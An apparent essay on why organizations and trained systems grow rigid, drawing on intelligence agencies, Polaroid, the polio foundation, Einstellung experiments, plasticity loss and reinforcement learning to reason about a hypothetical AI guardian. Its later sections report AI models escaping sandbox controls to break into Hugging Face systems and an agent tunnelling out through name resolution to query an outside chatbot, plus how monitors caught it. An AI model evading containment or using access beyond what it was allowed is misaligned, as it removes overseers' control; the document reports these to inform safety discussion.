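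Others blame individual leaders. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, argued that daily meetings of senior officials had prevented attacks around the start of 2000 and that similar pressure in the summer of 2001 might have exposed the hijackers. Zegart answered with the case of Diana Dean, a customs inspector who stopped a nervous driver coming off a ferry from Canada in December 1999. He was carrying explosives to blow up Los Angeles airport. Dean said she stopped him because of her training and experience, and customs records show that her agency was under no special alert. Her account and the records undermine the best example of successful leadership, but they do not prove that leadership would have made no difference in 2001.

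In her explanation, the agencies' internal habits are one of three causes. The others are the self-interest of politicians and officials, who gained little from reform, and a system of government that makes legislation easy to block. She also doubted that population ecology could help explain agencies, because they seldom die. In one sample she cites, 85% of the American government agencies operating in 1923 still existed fifty years later. If the replacement thesis holds, a government will therefore accumulate agencies that no longer suit their work.

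Even the 9/11 attacks changed only some of this. Brookings' *9/11 and the reinvention of the U.S. intelligence community* describes how Congress created a new office in 2004 to coordinate the agencies. At the FBI, a new director with strong political support made better computers one of his priorities. By February 2005, the bureau had spent $170 million on an electronic filing system that did not work. It badly wanted to change by then, but it had never developed the skills to manage such a project.

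A guardian might not have the FBI's trouble with computers, but it could face the same problem of authority. Its makers might, for good reasons, reserve the right to approve any change in its priorities. If they were slow to agree among themselves, the guardian would respond late even if its beliefs were accurate and its methods excellent, and making the guardian more flexible would not help.

### Polaroid and the profits from film

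Polaroid, the American company known for instant photography, was good at making cameras and the special film for them. It sold the cameras cheaply and made most of its profit on the film. Digital cameras threatened this arrangement because they need no film.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how managers' understanding of the world affects which skills a firm builds, through a detailed history of Polaroid's response to digital imaging. Polaroid saw the technology coming and invested in it early. Its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but the company did not sell one until 1996. Senior managers still believed that a photography company makes its money from consumables such as film, so a camera without film looked to them like a poor business, however good the pictures were.

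The rigid part was thus a belief about what counts as success. Such a belief can waste skills that an organization already has. A fire chief might judge every purchase by how many minutes it saves at house fires. That chief could employ a chemist who knows all about sodium and still reject each of the chemist's requests, because none of them saves a minute. Similarly, a guardian that rated its projects by how many known threats they stopped would put its own research on unfamiliar threats last in every budget, even if nobody forbade that research.

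Besides managers' beliefs, a firm's identity may also be a cause. *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* examines the role of this identity, meaning what insiders and outsiders regard as core about the firm. People's shared idea of what kind of company they work for limits what they consider legitimate for it to do. The effect of identity is hard to separate from that of a belief about profits when both favour film.

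Polaroid's managers may also have been largely right. Digital cameras may have been a much worse business than film, in which case more flexible managers would have led the company into a market where it could not support itself. The history of Kodak, the largest American film maker, gives this some support. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) draws on internal documents from the half-century before the company's bankruptcy and reports "limited evidence of inertia". Kodak invested heavily in research, sold several digital products and bought firms with promising technologies. From the 1980s it also ran separate units to develop digital imaging. Kodak evidently worked hard to change and still failed, so Polaroid's failure does not by itself prove that rigidity was to blame.

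A firm in that position could reasonably close and return its remaining assets to shareholders, but a protector does not have that option while people still depend on it.

### A charity that outlived polio

In January 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to "lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. It became very good at raising money and organizing volunteers. From 1949 it funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, and in 1954 it organized a trial with 1.8 million schoolchildren, according to March of Dimes' *Our history*. In 1955 the vaccine proved effective. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and, according to Time, fewer than 1,000 by 1962.

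Everyone could see that polio, the threat the foundation knew, was disappearing, so this is not a case of an unfamiliar threat. In 1957 the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation's volunteers. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the foundation's problem as what would happen to the volunteers' energy and devotion once they had done the job. In 1958 the foundation changed its mission to preventing birth defects, and it later became the March of Dimes.

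Hannan and Freeman ranked stated goals as the hardest feature of an organization to change, but the foundation changed its goals within three years of the vaccine's success. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, it first adopted a broader mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after narrowing its work to birth defects. The theory predicts this pattern of danger followed by recovery when an organization changes its core.

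Several things made the change possible. The evidence was unmistakable because polio cases kept falling. The foundation could not realistically carry on as before, since donors would not pay indefinitely to fight a disease that had nearly disappeared. It could also keep using many of its skills. Volunteers who had collected money for polio could collect it for birth defects, and an office that had funded research on one medical problem could fund research on another. The foundation needed only a new purpose, and it could choose one that suited those skills.

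British planners had none of these advantages. Flu remained dangerous, so they had to keep preparing for it while considering other diseases, and they saw no fall in cases to show that their plan was out of date. They also could not choose the next virus. The case is therefore of little use for learning how to meet a novel hazard, but it is evidence against the idea that long success at one task always keeps an organization from changing its goals.

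The March of Dimes may also be unusual, because charities that achieve their aim and then close leave fewer people to write their histories. It may have changed its goal in order to preserve itself. The change still helped babies, because a report it published in 1976 led to regional networks of intensive care for newborns. But the makers of a protective AI might not want it to find a new purpose once it had finished the old one.

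### Cases that people chose for their endings

Polaroid's troubles and the foundation's survival make them interesting to write about, and the British government would not have set up its Inquiry without the pandemic. Zegart writes that in 1999 she planned to compare how well different American foreign policy agencies had adapted to the end of the Cold War, but the officials and experts she asked told her that none had done particularly well. That left her little variation to study, so she needed a dramatic event, which the September 11 attacks provided.

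Choosing cases by outcome can make a common habit look like a cause. Suppose 80 out of 100 countries ignored most of the findings of their pandemic exercises, and that this did not affect how many people died. Inquiries in the ten worst-hit countries would find ignored warnings in about eight of them, and in each of those eight, ignoring the warnings would seem to explain the deaths. Inquiries in the ten least affected countries would find ignored warnings just as often, but governments seldom hold inquiries when they have avoided a disaster.

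Studies of the Global Health Security Index avoid this problem by comparing countries regardless of how they fared. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores correlated with higher death rates (0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55.

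Part of the early result may come from how countries counted deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear link between a country's score and its reported death rate 300 days after its first case. After correcting for missing data and population age, it found that each additional 10% on the index was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, though the margin of error just reached zero. Preparation therefore seems to have helped somewhat in general, despite the failures of the two top-ranked countries. But the index measures broad capacity rather than practice against one disease, so it cannot show whether specializing in flu did harm. A high rank also meant less than many people assumed, because the first edition had found health security weak everywhere and no country fully prepared, as GHS Index's *The U.S.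 and COVID-19* stresses.

Hindsight causes a different problem, because people who know what happened can easily pick out the warnings that mattered. American agencies intercept several million conversations a day, and the Covid-19 Inquiry judged more than 18,000 documents to be relevant to preparedness alone. Collections of that size will contain warnings about many things that never happened. Zegart and Hallett reduce this problem by relying on findings that officials had beforehand, such as the 340 recommendations and the conclusions of Exercise Cygnus. Those findings show that the weaknesses were known, but not that fixing them would have prevented the attacks or saved a particular number of lives.

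Case histories are more reliable when they identify which part of an organization was rigid. A study of failure rates would count the CIA and the FBI as successes because both still exist, and it would not show why either agency had been slow. The detailed record shows that American officials saw the threat from al Qaeda but lacked the authority to reorganize, so more warnings would have done little good. British officials had also seen the danger of coronaviruses, but their plans limited contact tracing to small outbreaks, a restriction that a new rule and a larger budget could have changed. These findings do not depend on what caused the disaster, since Tenet's agencies, for example, would have ignored his order about promotions even if al Qaeda had never attacked.

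## Controlled experiments on people and on neural networks

An experimenter can give practice to one group, withhold it from another, and set both the same unfamiliar problem. This roughly reproduces, on a small scale, a comparison that is impossible with historical cases, such as how the CIA would have handled al Qaeda in the 1990s with less practice against the Soviet Union.

### Water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins did this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In the version in *Mind the Trap*, a later study of the effect, one puzzle has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solver fills the second jar, then pours off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). Several more puzzles can be solved the same way. The solver then gets one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works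 (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker.

Luchins gave people five practice jar puzzles, then two that had both a long and a short solution. More than 80% missed the short one, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts*. The next puzzle could only be solved the short way (for example, measuring 6 units with jars that hold 14, 39 and 8), and 64% of people failed it. In a comparison group that had not done the practice puzzles, 5% failed.

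The stronger of the two claims about practised protectors is that practice makes them do worse than less practised ones at the same unfamiliar task. Practice had stopped people from looking for another method rather than removed a skill, since everyone involved could subtract 8 from 14. More practice also seems to make the effect worse. Luchins had reported informally that the amount of practice made no difference, but when Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice puzzles from none to forty, flexibility fell linearly as the number rose.

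Psychologists call this a mental set, or *Einstellung*. It differs from a competency trap, in which the better method does worse at first because nobody has practised it. Here the short method would have worked better on the first attempt, and anyone who compared the two would have switched. The problem is closer to the one with the fire dispatcher's card.

A mental set can be easy to break. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). *Mind the Trap* reports that mindfulness practice also reduces this rigidity. But Luchins already knew that a shorter solution existed when he gave his warning.

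### Chess players and the second-best move

To test whether experts have the same trouble as people who have practiced puzzles for a few minutes, Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One, the "smothered mate", took five moves and is a famous sequence that young players learn early. The other took three moves and was less familiar. The researchers gave the players unlimited time and told them to find the shortest win.

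The players all saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win, usually for less than ten seconds. Every grandmaster found the three-move win, as did half of the international masters, 18% of the masters, and none of the candidate masters, the weakest group of experts. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter win found it.

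To measure the effect, they gave weaker players only the altered position. Candidate masters who could see the familiar solution did as badly as average players who could not. The two groups are about three standard deviations apart in playing strength, and an average player would normally have no chance of beating a candidate master.

In a second experiment, players had five minutes to find the best move in more ordinary positions. The researchers also showed twelve other experts the problems and solutions from both experiments and asked how many players would find the better solution.

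| Players | Experts' prediction | Found the better solution |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: international masters | 86% | 50% |
| First experiment: masters | 74% | 18% |
| First experiment: candidate masters | 59% | 0% |
| Second experiment: international masters and grandmasters | 97% | 92% |
| Second experiment: masters | 89% | 69% |
| Second experiment: candidate masters | 73% | 35% |

The experts' predictions were too high in every row, and the error was largest for the weakest players. People who have just seen the better solution evidently find it hard to imagine missing it. The players had the same difficulty. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that when the researchers told players the quick checkmate had been available in the previous position, one insisted that it must have been a different problem.

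Players' eye movements help explain this. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, found that a player's first idea draws attention towards information that fits it and away from information that does not. This happens even while players believe they are looking for alternatives, so their honest report of having searched is weak evidence that they did.

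Greater expertise clearly reduced the effect, but the best players may have known the rarer solutions better. A third experiment tried to reduce that advantage by testing twelve specialists in a single line of play. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the second, one changed detail ruled it out. The third position kept that detail but had other changes that made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the plan but dismissed it. The best players were dissatisfied with the alternatives and reexamined it. Bilalić and colleagues still attribute much of this success to knowledge, because correctly judging the alternatives led the grandmasters to reexamine the plan.

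These results do not show that experts do worse than beginners. On the easiest problem in the second experiment, every expert found the better move, while fewer than half of the average players did. The familiar solution made strong players perform worse than they would have without it, a smaller handicap than the one Luchins found. Similarly, in a bridge study that Bilalić and colleagues review, experts had more trouble than novices adapting when researchers changed the deep structure of the game, but they still played better.

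Some of the other studies they review are less reassuring. Waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, apparently because they were used to keeping drinks from spilling. Expert bush firefighters made opposite predictions about how the same fire would spread, depending on how the researchers presented it, and only a senior expert resolved the contradiction. Bilalić and colleagues object that serving drinks does not make anyone an expert in judging angles, which is a fair objection to a general claim that experts are inflexible. But a novel hazard may well lie just outside the field in which a protector became an expert, so the bartenders may be the better comparison.

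### Networks that stop learning

A neural network has layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If a unit's weights come to make its total negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so training stops changing them. The unit is called "dead", and the network has fewer units that can still learn.

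Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new tasks. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in several kinds of network in a 2024 *Nature* study. They trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, then beavers from geese, according to Amii (2024), an Alberta research institute that several of them belong to. In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy on such choices fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would score 50%. As many as 90% of a network's units could become inactive. The networks also failed to relearn things they had learned and then forgotten.

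The remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets some of the least useful units to new random weights. In MacPherson (2024), *Deep learning methods lose their ability to learn over time*, Dohare explains that the initial pattern of connections made learning possible, and that resetting units restores that pattern. The resets resemble staff turnover in March's model. With continual backpropagation, networks learned for much longer, sometimes apparently without limit.

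Those networks were small and mostly worked with images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

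Learning other languages improved the models' Vietnamese at first, then made it worse. The smallest models got worse from the second cycle, while one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points, *T* = 0.000013 × *P* raised to the power 0.8269, where *P* is the number of parameters (excluding the table that represents individual tokens) and *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model ten times as large can therefore train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

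They conclude that size can delay the loss but not prevent it. The delay could be very long. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, but this is a large extrapolation because the formula was fitted to models thousands of times smaller. The measured effects were also small, a percent or two in the larger models.

The cause is less clear than it seemed in 2024. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while its learning kept getting worse. The size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention layers, which determine which earlier words the model uses, did not change consistently with the decline either. Without an agreed cause, it is hard to be confident that resetting units would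 work as well in a large language model.

Researchers also disagree about how much abrupt change matters. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, whereas a word like "sick" acquires a new meaning over years while the old one survives. When they blended each task gradually into the next, networks lost much less plasticity. Training on a mixture of old and new examples, and slowly increasing the share of new ones, is also a partial remedy when the change itself is sudden. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline even in small models that trained on all eight languages at once, with no change of task. Abrupt change may therefore make the loss worse, but the loss may also occur without it.

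### Language models that become harder to fine-tune

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives it general ability, and fine-tuning on a smaller, specialized set of examples then teaches it a particular behavior, such as following instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretraining can go on too long.

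The experiment used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had released copies from different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, a copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both had the same instruction training, the longer-trained copy was worse, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a copy with half as much pretraining. The pretraining results didn't reveal this decline, because they had improved steadily.

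To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. They found the same pattern with fine-tuning, which also changes the weights.

A simplified network that learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, shows how this can happen. Each new pattern gives the noise more to disrupt, and if the pattern is weak, this can add more error than learning it removes. Let σ be the strength of the next pattern, *d* the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise. Learning that pattern changes the network's error after the noise by at least (2*d*γ² − σ)σ. If 2*d*γ² is 1, learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers the error by up to 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25.

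Fine-tuning in smaller steps reduces the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning enough of the new skill. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That agrees with the later formula from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, although the two groups trained and tested their models differently.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier precaution, which is to use stronger weight decay during pretraining. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and many developers set its strength to 0.1. In models with up to four billion parameters, stronger decay led to better results after fine-tuning. For a one-billion-parameter model with unusually long pretraining, a setting of 0.1 gave the best score before fine-tuning and 0.3 gave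 the best score after it. A developer who chose the setting by the first score would have unknowingly picked the less adaptable model. This is a little like Hannan and Freeman's argument that selection for present performance favours organizations that are hard to change. This conflict between the scores is not inevitable, though, because the same setting was best on both in the largest model tested.

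Loss of plasticity and harder fine-tuning both resemble the age-related form of structural inertia, because the system's capacity to change declines as training goes on. They are not competency traps, since the network has no better procedure going unused. In small networks, resetting units is a known remedy. For large language models, there are partial remedies, such as stronger weight decay, and training a new network from scratch on all the data is reliable but expensive.

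### Reinforcement learning and rare solutions

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent at problems they could already sometimes solve.

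The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@*k*. Consider a model that solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

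Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models from several families. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the untrained model's answers to 25 hard problems it had solved only rarely, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

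The untrained model was also already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, widened the range of problems that the model being trained could solve.

The narrowing follows from how the training works. During some of the training, Yue and colleagues' models made eight attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time, so the correct solution usually gets no reward. Training on other problems keeps changing the same weights and may make that solution even rarer. With 32 attempts, the chance of complete failure drops to 52%, and Yue and colleagues found that using 32 attempts helped slightly.

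This is the closest match to a competency trap in the experiments on networks. The model gets better at what it does often and loses a rare alternative because it rarely uses it. In the usual trap, the familiar procedure still gives acceptable results, whereas here the rare solution may be the only correct one.

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes much longer training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Such training often penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy to let the model keep changing. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Higher scores could still come from greater consistency, but *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites evidence that prolonged training let a model solve some puzzles beyond its original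 range. It also reports that, after reinforcement learning in stages, a model solved all the puzzles its researchers had designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

Two papers partly support both sides of the argument. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training has nothing to reward when every attempt at a problem fails, and proposes a curriculum to provide the missing structure. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) confirms that ordinary training can make a model stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally. It also tests a remedy on 3,000 problems. The remedy strengthens correct solutions as usual where the original model already has enough of them. Where correct solutions are rare, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which preserved those solutions in the test.

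*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original model already succeeded in about 23.5% of single attempts, so the problems were not near the limit of its ability. The same study continued training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, which raised accuracy from 30% to 40.8%. Its researchers consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

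As of late 2026, short reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable but sometimes removes its rarest ones, while longer or better-structured training can add new abilities. The loss of rare abilities is a known risk, and several remedies work, at least in small models and on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### A new algorithm for an old problem

Recent results make it hard to believe the pessimistic reading of these experiments, that heavy training leaves a system able only to repeat what it already knew. In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of simple logical conditions. Under a well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of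 values to choose. Researchers had used the conjecture for years to argue that other problems were hard. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes it, with no human input. OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture in the same month. That refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

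Claude could not have copied its solution from its training data, since nobody had published one. It also had to go against an assumption that much published work relied on, which is roughly what Luchins's practised solvers failed to do. So whatever narrowing happens in small models does not stop a far more capable and heavily trained system from finding something new.

The discovery does not show whether training narrowed the model in other ways. Nobody has compared it with a less trained version given many more attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with their models. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to exploration. Someone had already stated the problem, failed attempts did no harm, and a proof could be checked. A new type of threat may lack all three advantages.

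### Malware detectors and next year's malware

Malware detectors provide a more direct test because they already protect people against an opponent that keeps changing. A typical detector learns from programs that analysts have labelled harmless or malicious, then classifies new ones. Researchers can measure how its performance changes over time by training it on one year's programs and testing it on programs from later years.

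For a long time, published tests of malware detectors often mixed old and new programs, so the detectors effectively trained on programs newer than some they were tested on, as Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *TESSERACT*. They re-examined three Android malware detectors on about 129,000 apps from a three-year period, keeping the dates in order, and found that earlier results had been too optimistic.

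Malware detectors can deteriorate quickly. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on a year of apps and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A score of 0.76 could mean that the detector misses about a quarter of malicious apps and about a quarter of its alarms are false. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, also found that standard detectors deteriorated over time.

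Retraining helps a great deal. Chen and colleagues had their system choose a limited number of new apps for analysts to label, then retrained it with those labels. It missed 9% of malicious apps, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of this kind, and raised fewer false alarms. Its performance stayed fairly steady over seven years.

A detector whose owners retrain it every year, when malware changes every few months, is inert in Hannan and Freeman's relative sense. But neither their explanation nor the competency trap accounts for the decline. The detector hasn't become harder to change, and success hasn't made it less likely to try alternatives. Its training data is out of date, and a new detector trained on the same data would do just as badly. These studies therefore show how quickly a protector can fall behind, but not that long practice makes it fall behind faster.

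The remedy also depends on somebody recognizing the new malware. Analysts can label only a small fraction of new apps, so systems like this one pick out those the detector is least sure about. That works well when new malware looks odd, but if it looks harmless, the detector may confidently classify it that way. No analyst will then examine it, and the next round of retraining will not include it.

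## Arguments for and against a guardian growing rigid

The owners of an outdated malware detector can retrain it or buy another. A guardian might be much harder to correct, for four reasons. Its makers would select it for reliability and accountability. Its parts would come to depend on each other. Its successes would remove evidence it needed to learn from, and it might have no rival to replace it.

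### Approval before every change

Hannan and Freeman began by assuming that selection in modern societies favours reliable and accountable organizations. Governments and AI companies already apply similar standards to the most capable AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet laws in California and the European Union, commits the company to documenting why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must also revise its report on a model if further training changes what the model can do.

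Two later OpenAI documents extend these demands. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. A model can enter the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

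Although OpenAI did not write these rules for a guardian, similar rules would probably cover one because it would be a very capable model. They would slow it down, since a guardian that can rewrite its procedures overnight would still need three months to reorganize if a review took that long.

Reviews could also favor changes that address known hazards, because there is far more evidence about these than about novel ones. Suppose engineers propose 80 changes that would help against known hazards and 20 that might help against novel ones. If reviewers approve 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, they let through 48 and 2, and the share aimed at novel hazards falls from 20% to 4% without anyone deciding to neglect them. OpenAI's framework covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and it currently lists four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;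 harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Makers who tested a guardian against a list like this would know much less about how it would handle anything else.

However, Hannan and Freeman also assumed that a reproducible structure resists change, and that depended on human habit. The people who write a review can see the delay it causes and can shorten it in an emergency. The framework also requires OpenAI to record the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold, though the record can include only conditions that someone thought of.

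OpenAI has changed its rules fairly quickly. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting a rulebook it admitted was out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and the November document describes the stricter rules that followed. Five months is fast for a large company, but it may still be slow by Hannan and Freeman's relative measure, since AI models also change a great deal in that time. It also took a break-in to start the process. The demand for accountability is therefore a good reason to expect delay and a bias towards known hazards, but a weaker reason to expect that a guardian would become steadily harder to change.

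### Entangled parts

The economist Robin Hanson uses "rot" for the way some systems lose their ability to change. The clearest case in his *Will World Government Rot?* is software. As customers and hardware change, programmers alter a large system in haphazard ways, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Every further change then becomes more expensive, so the programmers make fewer. Restructuring the system helps for a while, but its owners nearly always end up replacing it with one written from scratch. Legal systems also become more complex and harder to change, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did.

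Programmers call the accumulated burden of such shortcuts technical debt. Machine learning adds a kind that is hard to see, because one component can learn to compensate for the faults of another. Suppose a guardian's detector overstates the severity of every chemical leak by 20%, and its planner has learned to reduce the detector's estimates to match. If engineers correct the detector, the planner will still reduce the estimates, so it will treat a leak of severity 100 as one of about 83. The repair will have made the guardian worse, and the engineers could not have foreseen this by reading the planner's code. If ten learned components all use each other's outputs, there are 90 places where this could happen, and with a hundred components there are 9,900.

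In the cascade model of Hannan and colleagues, connections between an organization's parts make it more intricate, so each change takes longer to complete and carries more risk. A guardian that grew by adding a component for each new threat would follow the path Hanson describes.

Some of Hanson's evidence is weaker than the rest. He cites research that older firms grow more slowly and concludes that individual firms rot, but a firm may also slow down because it already has most of its possible customers. He acknowledges that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. He also leaves the main question open, asking whether global governance is more like software and empires, which decay, or more like a biosphere or a competitive industry, which keeps accumulating innovations, and whether keeping such a system simple and modular would be enough to protect it.

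An AI that writes software quickly would make starting again much less work. Engineers could run the new version beside the old one, feed both the same warnings, and switch when the new one did at least as well. But nearly all of those warnings would concern known hazards, so the comparison could miss that the new version lacks an ability the old one rarely used.

Outsiders would also have adapted to the old version. Suppose hospitals keep small stocks of antiviral drugs because the guardian has always warned them of outbreaks two months ahead. A replacement that detects more kinds of outbreak but gives only one month's notice would leave them short. Someone would have to persuade thousands of hospitals to hold larger stocks before the switch, and faster programming would not speed that up much.

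### Disasters that never happen

Levinthal and March thought that successful organizations learn too little because they seldom fail. A guardian would have an additional problem, because its interventions would determine which failures anybody saw. Suppose it stops 100 research projects in a year because it judges that each could cause a catastrophe, and no catastrophe happens. The record would look the same whether 50 of the projects were dangerous or none were. Banks have this difficulty with the loans they refuse, since they never find out which of those applicants would have repaid.

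A quiet record can also make a dangerous world look safe. Suppose that, without a guardian, catastrophes would happen either once every five years or once every 500 years, and the guardian does not know which. If it prevents all of them, it will see none in either case, so it will learn nothing about which is true. If it prevents 90%, it should expect one every 50 years in the dangerous world and one every 5,000 years in the safe one. The probability of 20 years without a catastrophe is then about 67% in the dangerous world and almost 100% in the safe one. After 20 such years, a guardian that reasoned correctly would shift its odds by a factor of about 1.5 towards the safe world. In the dangerous world, about two guardians in three would see no catastrophe in that time and shift towards the wrong conclusion, even though they reasoned correctly.

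Prevention can leave evidence of whether a threat was real. If investigators seize a laboratory, they can test whether the virus in its freezer would have spread. Small failures are informative too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and restored limited access.

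A later incident at OpenAI shows how quickly a company can learn when it notices a failure. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a route to the internet through the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within fifteen minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocks. For research on its most advanced models, it now has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

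The problem of missing feedback is therefore worst for a hazard that has no milder form. OpenAI learned a good deal from questions to a chatbot, and those questions did little harm. A guardian could not learn this way from a hazard that kills everyone the first time it appears. The more thoroughly it dealt with minor incidents of other kinds, the fewer chances it would have to discover faults in its methods.

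### No rival to take its place

According to the replacement thesis, populations of organizations adapt mainly when new members replace old ones. If 5% of a country's fire services closed each year and services trained for chemical fires took their place, about 64% would be of the new kind after twenty years. There can be no such gradual shift with a sole guardian, because replacing it changes the whole population at once. If people replace it only when it fails, that failure may be the catastrophe they wanted it to prevent.

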